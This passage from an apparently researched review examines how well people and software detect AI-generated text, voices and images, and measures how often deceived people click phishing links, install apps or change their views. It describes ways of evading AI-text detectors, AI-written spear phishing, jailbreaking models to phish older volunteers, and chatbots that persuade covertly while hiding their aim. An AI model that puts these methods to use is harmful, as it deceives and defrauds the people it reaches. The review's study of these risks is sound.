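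Listeners also can't ask questions when they hear only a clip. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions, because listeners did better with longer and unscripted speech. That advice is plausible but goes beyond their evidence. Their clones read out answers that a person had already given, whereas a live AI system has to compose its own replies in time. Listeners recognised such systems much more easily in Li and colleagues' recordings of spoken dialogue. A fraudster could instead do the talking and use voice conversion to sound like someone else, which would preserve many of the natural pauses and hesitations that the clones lacked.

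## Reviews of many studies, and machines as judges

Results for chats, essays, code and voices range from guessing to near-perfect accuracy, and several researchers have tried to sum up such results in a single figure. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. They finished searching in October 2024, so the fakes came from systems that developers have since replaced. On average, people were right 55.5 per cent of the time. The preprint, which had the title *As good as chance*, gives these figures:

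| Material | Results combined | Average accuracy | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62% | 38–83% |
| Video | 26 | 57% | 48–67% |
| Images | 18 | 53% | 42–65% |
| Text | 15 | 52% | 37–66% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 49–62% |

Diel and colleagues describe all of these as chance level because every range includes 50 per cent. But the range for audio also includes 80 per cent, so it doesn't show that listeners were guessing. The ranges are too wide to be explained by a lack of participants. Even if only a tenth of the participants had made one judgement each, luck would have moved the overall average by about 1 percentage point either way. The reported range extends more than 6 points either way, so the studies must have differed greatly from one another.

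The preprint also reports that people have a 39 per cent chance of detecting a deepfake, "which is worse than chance". But if half the items were fake and both averages describe the same judgements, people also wrongly judged about 28 per cent of real items to be fake. In that case, they told fake items from real ones slightly better than chance (d′ = 0.30), but tended to answer "real".

In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found almost the same average accuracy, 56.1 per cent, in 36 studies of still pictures of faces. Unlike the other review, they concluded that people do better than chance. Both reviews found higher accuracy, 65 and 62 per cent, in experiments that tried to improve detection, for example by giving people feedback.

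### Why an average says little about one setting

In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and early 2026. Ramos did not average their results, because their designs, materials, participants and measures differed too much. Accuracy ranged from 28 per cent, for 20 language instructors judging Arabic translations, to 100 per cent, for two expert poets judging poetry. Seventeen studies reported no confidence that people could beat chance, six reported that they could, and seven drew no clear conclusion.

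Just as a group's score can hide a few experts, an average over studies can hide a setting where people do very well. Nine studies at 51 per cent and one at 95 per cent have the same average as ten studies at 55.4 per cent. The average also depends on which experiments researchers ran, and nobody chose those experiments to represent the fakes people meet in daily life.

Even studies of the same kind of document gave very different results. Among the studies that Ramos collected, Vaccaro and colleagues found that 17 medical school admissions readers identified the authorship of personal statements with 56 per cent accuracy, while Goodman and colleagues found that two raters of statements for a physical therapy programme reached 97 and 99 per cent. Accuracy also depends on which system generated the content and whether people suspect an AI. In a study by Högemann, Betke and Thomas, people recognised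 63.7 per cent of AI images overall but only 29 per cent of those from one model, FLUX.1-dev. In a small study by Kober, Streit and Wood, accuracy was 85 per cent among people who knew their conversation partner might be an AI and 52 per cent among those who did not.

Counting significant results is no safer than averaging. Ramos found that only 8 of 34 estimates were clearly above 50 per cent, but calculated the margin of error from the number of raters, ignoring how many items each one judged. Ramos therefore treated the two nearly perfect raters in Goodman and colleagues' study as only two observations, and did not count their result as clearly better than chance.

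Sorting studies by their authors' conclusions can also mislead. Barrington and colleagues' study of voice clones is among the 17 pessimistic ones, and Lavan and colleagues' is among the six optimistic ones. But listeners detected clones much better in Barrington's study than in Lavan's, where only the generic voices were easy to recognise.

Ramos searched one database and screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 records. Russell and colleagues' study of people who write with AI is not among the 30.

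The ranking of media by how accurately people judge them also varies between studies. In Ramos's review, people did best with voices, then images, then text, but only three of the studies used voices. Ivory and colleagues had the same 172 people judge both faces and voices and found the opposite order, with 65 per cent accuracy for faces and 54 per cent for voices. The voices were Lavan and colleagues' hard-to-detect clones, so a different choice of clips might have reversed the order again. People who did well with faces were hardly more likely to do well with voices, as scores on one task accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores on the other.

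### One method for six tasks

A review is limited to the methods of the studies it covers. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (latest version September 2025), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues instead applied nearly the same method to six tasks. They collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models, and many of the models were several years old. Another 1,916 people then judged answers one at a time, half of which came from humans.

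In the language tasks, people and models wrote captions for pictures, gave a word they associated with another word, or held a conversation. In the vision tasks, they named the main colour of a picture, named three things in it, or moved their gaze across it (the models predicted where a person would look). The researchers also trained simple classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to tell human answers from machine answers. The d′ values are calculated from the published percentages.

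| Task | Hits, human judges | False alarms, human judges | d′, human judges | d′, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 46% | 33% | 0.34 | 1.54 |
| Word associations | 47% | 42% | 0.13 | – |
| Conversations | 47% | 34% | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| Main colour | 61% | 45% | 0.40 | Worse than people |
| Objects | 63% | 47% | 0.41 | 1.86 |
| Eye movements | 50% | 37% | 0.33 | 1.65 |

People could barely separate humans from machines in any of the tasks. They did worst with word associations, where they had only one word to judge. Results varied more by model than by task. Judges recognised 37 per cent of captions by the model BLIP as machine-made, and 60 per cent of those by ClipCap.

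The eye-movement result is better evidence about the judges than about the models. When Zhang and colleagues placed the same eye movements over the wrong pictures as a check, judges were right only half the time. Most people have never had to judge where somebody else's eyes should go, but the judges did recognise 82 per cent of cruder faults, such as a gaze stuck at one random point.

The classifiers were much better than people at most tasks. For word associations, they recognised 91 per cent of the machine answers, compared with 47 per cent for people, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?* The 91 per cent figure overstates their ability, because some models produced an association by picking the nearest word on a numerical map of word meanings, and the classifiers measured distances on maps of the same kind.

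The classifiers had also learned from far more labelled examples than the people had. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave people feedback on at most a few dozen answers and retrained the classifiers on equally few. People then did better than the classifiers on captions and about as well on conversations, but the classifiers kept their lead on word associations, objects and eye movements.

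A model that fools people can still be easy for a classifier to recognise. Judges called the chatbot BlenderBot 3 human 67 per cent of the time when it talked to a copy of itself, compared with 64 per cent for people talking to each other. Yet BlenderBot was the easiest of the chatbots for the classifier to recognise, even from single sentences.

Judges also did better when they asked the questions themselves. In the main test, they read finished chats between partners who were not trying to unmask each other, and GPT-3.5 was one of the better imitators. Zhang and colleagues then ran a live three-party test in which judges questioned GPT-3.5 and a person, and every judge identified the machine. Its replies sometimes gave it away by refusing a question and stating that it was an AI. When the researchers instead used Llama 3 70B with its safeguards removed, judges made mistakes, though fewer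 as the chats grew longer.

### Software that reads chat transcripts

*Inverse Turing Bench* (June 2026) tested software on transcripts from Jones and Bergen's three-party chats. For each of the 557 pairs of transcripts, the software had to pick the one with the human witness. The original judges' verdicts on the same pairs provide a comparison.

| Judge | All pairs | AI had no persona prompt | AI had the persona prompt | AI was ELIZA |
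|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89% | – | – | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% | 100% |
| Original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% | – |

GPTZero is a commercial detector that estimates the probability that a language model wrote a text. Such detectors use another model to measure how predictable the words are, because language models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Given one transcript at a time, GPTZero labelled 77 per cent correctly. Based on that figure, the formula for side-by-side judging predicts about 86 per cent accuracy on pairs, close to the 89 per cent GPTZero achieved.

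The persona prompt hardly affected GPTZero, although it told the models being judged to leave out full stops and apostrophes and to keep most replies under five words. But when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were the judges, their scores fell from near-perfect without the prompt to slightly above chance with it. They probably rely on much the same evidence as people do, such as tone and whether a reply fits the conversation, which the prompt changes. The comparison is not quite even, because the group without the prompt included ELIZA and GPT-4o, but Opus would still have scored about 95 per cent in that group without ELIZA.

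The judges' ranking reversed when the machine was ELIZA. Both language-model judges identified ELIZA every time, while GPTZero was right in 36 of 61 pairs, which is consistent with guessing. When the machine was one of the language models, GPTZero was right about 93 per cent of the time. It therefore detects language models rather than machines in general. ELIZA's wording may lack the statistical pattern of a language model because it fills in templates that a person wrote.

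Judges usually picked GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt as the human over a real person, yet its messages still differed measurably from human ones. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, this was a failure of readout, because the messages contained a signal that the judges did not use.

Software isn't always a better judge, though. DetectGPT, an open-source detector that also uses word probabilities, scored 46 per cent, and GPT-3.5 scored 40 per cent. The best judges were newer than the models they identified, so their training data may have included those models' output. The transcripts also contain only one persona, and the human judges had already asked questions designed to expose the machine, so a bot could be harder to detect in an ordinary conversation.

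The psychologist Stuart Watt proposed a machine judge in 1996 because he thought that a machine that could tell humans from machines as well as people do would show some grasp of other minds. GPTZero beat the human judges by using word statistics, which counts against that idea.

### Thresholds and false accusations

AI-text detectors produce a score, and someone must decide how high it has to be before a text counts as AI-written. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but lets more AI text through, as it does when a human judge applies a stricter cut-off.

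Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested this at the University of Chicago with 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, wrote a matching version of each. The table shows the results at a low threshold (0.1) and a high one (0.9).

| Detector | False alarms at 0.1 | False alarms at 0.9 | Opus 4 texts missed at 0.1 | Opus 4 texts missed at 0.9 |
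|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.10% | 0% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.71% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Originality.ai | 0.27% | 0.11% | 30% | 42% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 98% | 90% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

RoBERTa misses almost no AI text because it labels nearly everything as AI. Originality.ai labels too few texts as AI at these thresholds. It did much better when Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre, missing at most 4.4 per cent of Opus 4's texts in any genre. But they chose those thresholds using texts whose authorship they already knew, information that a teacher checking essays doesn't have.

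Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution first set a "policy cap", the highest rate of false alarms it will accept. It would then adjust each detector's threshold to stay under the cap and compare how much AI text the detectors miss. With a cap of 0.5 per cent, only Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text.

Very strict caps on false alarms are hard to verify, since a detector with none in 1,992 texts could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 0.15 per cent. The human texts also predate the use of chatbots to polish drafts. Jabarian and Imas note that an institution may want to treat a text with AI-corrected grammar differently from one written entirely by AI, which a yes-or-no verdict does not allow.

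The company GPTZero objected that the audit had used the wrong score, an average over sentences instead of the score for the whole document. In its own rerun, a December 2025 version of its detector wrongly flagged one human text and missed 0.7 per cent of the AI texts, compared with 1.1 per cent missed by Pangram. The objection is plausible, but the company was testing its own product and used a newer version than the audit had.

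The difference matters when AI text is rare. If an AI wrote 100 out of 10,000 texts, then at the audit's rates for GPTZero and Opus 4, the detector would flag 97 of them along with 70 human texts, so 58 per cent of the flagged texts would be AI-written. At the company's rates, it would flag 99 AI texts and about five human ones, which raises the share to 95 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the company's lower false-alarm rate, which is based on a single false alarm.

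### How to evade a detector

Short texts give detectors less evidence. Among restaurant reviews of fewer than 50 words written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPTZero missed 20 per cent and Pangram missed 7 per cent. Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to escape detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most genres, while Pangram still caught most.

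A newer test by the research group Epoch AI used detector versions from June 2026 and texts by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Each model wrote one set of passages from a short, plain request. For a second set, it read five passages by one of the human writers and then imitated that writer's style.

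| Detector | False alarms | Plain AI text missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

Plain prose from newer models was therefore no harder for the detectors to recognise than that from older ones, but they missed some passages when a model was given a few samples of a real author's writing to imitate. The effect was greatest when Gemini imitated scientists, with Pangram missing 16 of 33 passages. Scientific writing follows strict conventions, which may make a model's usual style less noticeable. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower the overall miss rate for imitations from 10 to 6 per cent for Pangram and from 11 to 9 per cent for GPTZero.

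The persona prompt in the chats described a style, whereas these prompts gave real examples of one. That may be why GPTZero detected the AI text more reliably in the chats, although the models and the length of the texts also differed. Anyone with five pages of an author's work can use the example-based method. Epoch AI did not test output that a person had then edited by hand.

A false alarm is also hard to contest. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that Pangram's founder has called the system a black box, because nobody can trace how it produces a result. A wrongly flagged student would have to prove authorship by other means, such as earlier drafts or an oral examination.

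## Experiments that measure what deceived people do

An AI that fools people does harm only if they then comply with a request to, for example, click a link, install an app or send money. Few experiments have measured this compliance, and for ethical reasons none tried to take participants' savings.

### From imitation to loss

An imitation costs somebody money only if five things happen. The deceiver must reach the person, who must suspect nothing, trust the deceiver enough to take a request seriously, and comply with it, and no later check, such as a bank refusing the payment, must stop the loss. Multiplying the number of people reached by the share who pass each later step gives a rough estimate of the number of victims.

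| | Reached | Do not suspect | Trust | Comply | No later check | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 70% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 700 |
| Better imitation | 100,000 | 90% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 900 |
| Twice the reach | 200,000 | 70% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1,400 |

Raising the share of people who do not suspect from 70 to 90 per cent multiplies the harm by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, while doubling the number of people reached doubles it. Even if nobody suspected the imitation, there would be only 1,000 victims. Improving an imitation matters more when it starts out poor. If clumsy messages put off 95 per cent of the people who receive them, a scammer who learned to fool half of all recipients would have ten times as many victims.

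Tests of indistinguishability cover only the second step, usually with judges who know that some of what they see comes from an AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for political campaigns. It separates a "receive" step from an "accept" step, since an argument can't change the mind of a voter who never hears it.

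The multiplication is too simple in at least two ways. It assumes that the later shares stay the same as the scammer contacts more people, although the extra people may be less promising targets. It also treats everyone who suspects something as safe, but someone who suspects only that a message comes from an AI may still follow its advice, while someone who suspects fraud probably won't.

### A week with an undisclosed AI

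In a romance scam, the scammer befriends or courts somebody online for weeks before asking for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) tested whether an AI could do the befriending. The 22 participants, mostly from a university community, exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed the study was about how people form relationships online. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI system that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced. All the chats were platonic.

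At the end of the week, participants reported more trust in the AI than in the human (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and feeling connected to the partner. They also rated the AI as somewhat more reliable, but chance could explain that difference (p = 0.076).

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46 per cent) complied when the AI asked, and about four (18 per cent) when the human asked. With so few participants, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 65 per cent for the AI and from 7 to 39 per cent for the human.

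Those ranges overlap, but everyone received both requests, so a fairer test counts only the people who complied with one partner and refused the other. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 3 per cent of the time. If only three of the four installed both, the split would be seven to one, and the figure would rise to 7 per cent. Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant, but by this test it is significant only in the first case.

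Another ten people enrolled but dropped out, for reasons that Gressel and colleagues say were unrelated to the study. Counting them as people who installed neither app would lower the rates to about 31 and 13 per cent.

The request was also easy to grant. The app was free, and both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so some participants may have assumed that a university would not ask them to install anything dangerous. This probably raised compliance with both partners. It doesn't explain the gap between them, but differences between the requests might. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app, and they gave different reasons for asking. Gressel and colleagues say that their compliance rates reflect trust and don't predict financial losses. In the real operations whose workers they interviewed, senior staff take over from the ordinary chatters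 to ask for money.

### Why the AI earned more trust

The AI's main advantage seems to have been attention. Participants sent it 70 to 80 per cent of all their messages, and one described it as "a very good listener". The human partners chatted as part of their normal jobs, without the months of practice or the pressure from a criminal boss that professional scammers have. More experienced or motivated humans might have done as well as the AI.

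The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the AI gained by passing as human. To measure that, the researchers would have needed another group who chatted with the same AI and knew it was an AI. Those people might have trusted an attentive chatbot nearly as much, or they might not have confided in it.

A few participants briefly doubted that the AI was human, but nearly all of them dismissed their doubts. When the AI forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, an ordinary excuse was enough to reassure them. After the week, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly.

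Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were. Hindsight bias could explain why the signs suddenly seemed clear, but not why people picked the right partner before anyone had told them which one was the AI. The question was in effect a three-party test, and 91 per cent accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9. That is better than Jones and Bergen's judges managed even against ELIZA, though those judges had minutes instead of a week. The AI was easy to recognise once participants compared the two partners and considered that one might be a machine, but they had no reason to do this during the week.

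### Clicks on AI-written emails

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into clicking a harmful link or revealing information such as a password. Spear phishing uses details about the recipient to make the email more convincing. The recipient needs to know whether the sender is genuine. Passing as human matters little here, because many honest companies send automated emails.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities. They randomly divided the recipients into four groups of about 25. The AI emails came mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results show what models could do two years ago.

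| Email | Tailored to | Clicked the link | People, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | University members in general | 12% | 3 |
| Written by human experts | The group as a whole | 54% | 13 or 14 |
| Written by AI | Each recipient | 54% | 13 or 14 |
| Written by AI with human help | Each recipient | 56% | 14 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the generic emails and the rest. But the identical click rates for experts and AI are much weaker evidence that the two are equally effective, because in groups this small the AI's true rate could be more than 25 percentage points above or below the experts'.

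The experts wrote one email meant to suit everyone in their group, while the AI system looked up each recipient online and wrote to them individually. The AI found accurate and useful information in 88 per cent of cases. The experiment can't show whether the AI would have matched the experts if both had the same information, or whether experts who researched each person would have beaten it.

Tailoring probably explains much of the gap between 12 and 54 per cent. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites earlier work in which information from social networks raised the success rate of phishing from 16 to 72 per cent. People can do this research without AI, but it takes them a long time, so AI's main effect may be to let scammers target more people individually. Heiding and colleagues estimate, from an economic model rather than observations of criminals,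 that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large.

The recipients had agreed to take part in a study and expected what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click. Also, a click alone usually wouldn't cause a loss in a real attack, because the victim would still have to type in a password or make a payment.

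### Older volunteers

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, with each person receiving one to three. Twelve people (11 per cent) clicked a link, so about 4.5 per cent of the emails succeeded. If a similar group received the same emails, the share who click could be from about 6 to 18 per cent.

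Nobody in this study received an email written by a person, so the 11 per cent shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people, but not that it works better than phishing written by people. The difference between this figure and the 54 per cent in the earlier experiment does not show that older people are more careful, because the earlier emails drew on research about each recipient and the two groups had signed up for different studies.

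Heiding and Lermen suspect that their result understates the danger, because the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days. Knowing about the study could also have raised the click rate, if some people clicked because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

One of those who clicked, a retired doctor aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money to a real phishing scam. The scam had succeeded at every step until his bank declined the transaction. Counting clicks alone would not distinguish his case from one in which the victim lost money.

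### Emails that arouse less suspicion

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues measured how suspicious AI-written phishing emails look, but not whether anyone would click. They generated the emails from people's public Instagram posts using five models, all now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku. Seventy Americans then rated five emails each, from 1 (not at all suspicious) to 5 (extremely suspicious). Three of the five were phishing emails, which were AI-written for half the participants and real ones from a database of reported attacks for the other half. The remaining two were harmless.

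The AI phishing emails scored 2.75 on average and the real phishing emails 4.44. The harmless emails scored 3.11 in the group that saw AI phishing and 2.83 in the group that saw real phishing. People were clearly more suspicious of real phishing than of harmless emails, but no more suspicious of AI phishing than of harmless emails.

The size of the gap depends partly on which emails were used for comparison. An attack enters such a database because someone recognised and reported it, so the most convincing human-written phishing is probably missing. The harmless emails came from the archive of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Messages between strangers at a defunct company may look odd to readers today, which would help explain why people rated them near the middle of the scale.

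The participants were not the emails' targets, so they could see that an email mentioned a hobby or a recent trip but not whether the detail was right. A real target would notice a mistake at once, but might be much more easily deceived by a correct detail. The researchers had also removed the links, which a careful reader would check. For these reasons, nobody can convert the ratings into a number of clicks.

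### A call in a familiar voice

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* studied seven pairs of relatives or friends. In each pair, one person volunteered their voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice that appeared to come from the volunteer's number.

The researchers found the combination highly persuasive. Participants thought it would work particularly well in a supposed family emergency, such as an arrest or a car accident. However, only seven people received calls, which is too few to give a useful compliance rate. Even if all seven had done what the caller asked, the true rate could be as low as 59 per cent.

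The study also can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the number. Someone who sees their sister's name on the screen already expects to hear her, and may overlook faults that would give a clone away in a listening test. To measure each effect, researchers would need to compare four kinds of call, with a cloned or an unfamiliar voice from a trusted or an unknown number. If people are deceived mainly because they trust the number, then the share of clones they recognise in short clips is a poor predictor of how many would fall for such a call.

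Participants saw no immediate defence except a family codeword that a scammer could not easily guess. A codeword works however good the clone is, because nobody has to judge a voice. Hanging up and calling the relative back should also usually work, since a scammer who fakes the relative's number normally can't answer calls to it. Both are later checks in the sense of the five steps, and both depend on people remembering them when they panic.

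### Persuasion without passing as human

In all these experiments, the deceiver pretended to be somebody else. Experiments on persuasion, which are much larger, help show whether an AI needs to pass as human to influence people.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The AIs were recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

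Conversations with randomly chosen members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points out of 100 compared with a chat about something unrelated. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the topics in advance and could earn bonuses, raised it by 8.3 points. The AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage did not come from seeming human. In one condition, the AI had to keep its messages about as short as the debaters' and write them about as slowly. Participants rated this version 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI.

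The slower version also made fewer checkable factual claims, 12 per conversation instead of about 37, and across the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims tended to change minds more. So this result doesn't show that seeming human makes an AI less persuasive. Any persuasiveness the AI gained from seeming more human was too small to make up for the lost information.

Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied. A fraudster might therefore benefit from making many false claims, though the experiments were about policy, not investments.

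The effect also extended to a small sum of real money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence. Giving part of an unexpected pound to a real charity is very different from transferring one's savings to a stranger.

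These effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and after about four and a half months the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Fading matters a great deal to a political campaign, which needs people to stay persuaded until polling day, but much less to a fraudster, who needs the victim to be convinced only until the money has gone.

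People can also change their views when they know from the start that they are talking to a machine. In a study of more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, supporters of Kamala Harris who chatted for about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved almost four points out of 100 towards him, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the researchers had told all of them they were talking to an AI.

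### Hidden identity and hidden intent

People can be deceived about whether they are talking to an AI or about what its operator is using it for. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A chatbot that says it is an AI can still manipulate people if it conceals whose interests it serves.

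Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared the effects of telling people that a chatbot is an AI and telling them its aim. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a GPT-5.6 model that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. A third saw no label, a third saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same label with the chatbot's aim and instructions. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 with the AI label alone, but only 6.3 when people also saw the aim and instructions.

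The AI label made little difference. An equivalence test, which few indistinguishability studies attempt, ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. But the label gave participants almost no new information, because even without it, 98 to 99 per cent said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can be persuasive when people know what it is, but not whether an AI that passed as human would be more persuasive.

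An experiment by Boissin and colleagues on conspiracy beliefs, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite, offers better evidence on that point. An AI's arguments worked about equally well whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. Hiding the AI's identity therefore seems to add little to its ability to change opinions by argument.

Hiding its aim helped the chatbot, since revealing it cut the effect by about half. The disclosure told people which position the chatbot would defend, what method it would use and that it had been instructed to conceal its purpose, so it is unclear which part reduced the effect. The result also applies only to people who stayed for the conversation, as participants had to. Outside a study, some would close the chat after reading the warning.

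A larger experiment seems to point the other way. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people could use a chatbot freely for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the corresponding shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

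These participants knew they were using a chatbot, so the experiment hid its intent to persuade but not its identity. The result is compatible with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's because the amount of persuasion differed between its conditions. The covert chatbot had to wait for the user to raise the subject, which may have happened rarely, while the open conversation was entirely about that subject. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, everyone discussed the policy, and only the disclosure varied. Hiding the aim may well make each argument more effective while leaving far fewer chances to argue.

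Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation (the "receive" step). Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and they acknowledge that such attention is hard to get outside a study. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects measured in studies have not appeared in real life.

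Unlike political persuasion, fraud fails if the scammer is honest about its purpose. Whether the scammer must also hide the use of AI depends on the scam. A caller who claims to be somebody's daughter must seem human, and so must an online friend who talks of meeting one day. A chatbot that recommends a worthless investment might do just as well if it introduced itself as an AI adviser, though none of these experiments tested that.

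## Fraud and covert AI accounts outside the laboratory

Researchers can count clicks and small donations in experiments, but to measure the cost of real fraud they need records from police, banks and the criminals themselves. Most official records depend on what victims report, and someone deceived by a good imitation may never learn that AI was involved.

### American complaints that mention AI

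The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) summarises about a million complaints of internet crime, with losses of $20.9 billion. It is the first in the series with a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* (2026). The FBI classed 22,364 of the complaints, with losses of $893 million, as "AI related".

That label means only that the complaint refers to AI. The total could therefore include someone who bought a worthless "AI trading robot" from a seller who used no AI, and it would miss someone who sent money to a cloned voice and still believes it was real. Nobody knows how common either error is, so the true losses could be higher or lower than $893 million.

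| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and other abuse of personal trust | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Emails posing as a boss or supplier | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Fake government officials | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
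| All complaints | $893 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

The FBI argues that the gap between the two investment figures shows that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. That may be true, but the gap would look the same if most investment scammers hadn't used AI. The low share for scams involving fake officials is just as ambiguous, because criminals may rarely use AI for them or may use it so well that victims don't notice.

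The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which cause unusually large losses, make up 19 per cent of the AI-related complaints but only 7 per cent of all complaints, so the gap doesn't show that AI doubles what a criminal can take. Among investment complaints alone, the average loss was about $145,000 when the complaint mentioned AI and $118,500 overall. For all other complaints, the averages were about $14,500 and $13,100. This comparison is rough because the FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints.

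### British reports and bank losses

Official figures for England, Wales and Northern Ireland are far smaller. Reports in which victims identified AI as a factor rose from 193 in the year to March 2025 to 956 the following year, and losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million (City of London Police, 2026). Investment fraud was again the largest group, often with a fake video of a celebrity recommending the scheme.

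Slides from the national reporting service Report Fraud (2026) put all fraud losses in 2024–25 at £2.6 billion. Even the later figure of £9.6 million is only about 0.4 per cent of that total. The American share is more than ten times as high. Criminals who target Americans may use AI more often, but a tenfold difference is more likely to come from how the two countries collect and label reports.

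The fivefold rise in British reports is also hard to interpret. Criminals probably used AI more, but victims had heard more about it and may have been quicker to suspect it. The reporting service also changed partway through the second year, when Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud in December 2025 (City of London Police, *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025*, 2026). With only 956 reports, a single loss of £1 million would make up a tenth of total losses.

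Banks also keep fraud records that don't depend on whether the victim noticed AI. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) groups payments that customers were tricked into making under eight types of scam. None is defined by AI, but cheap voice cloning should help some types more than others.

| Type of scam | Losses in 2025 | Compared with earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a bank or the police | £55.5 million | Lowest since 2020 |
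| Impersonating anyone else | £36.9 million | Lowest since 2020 |
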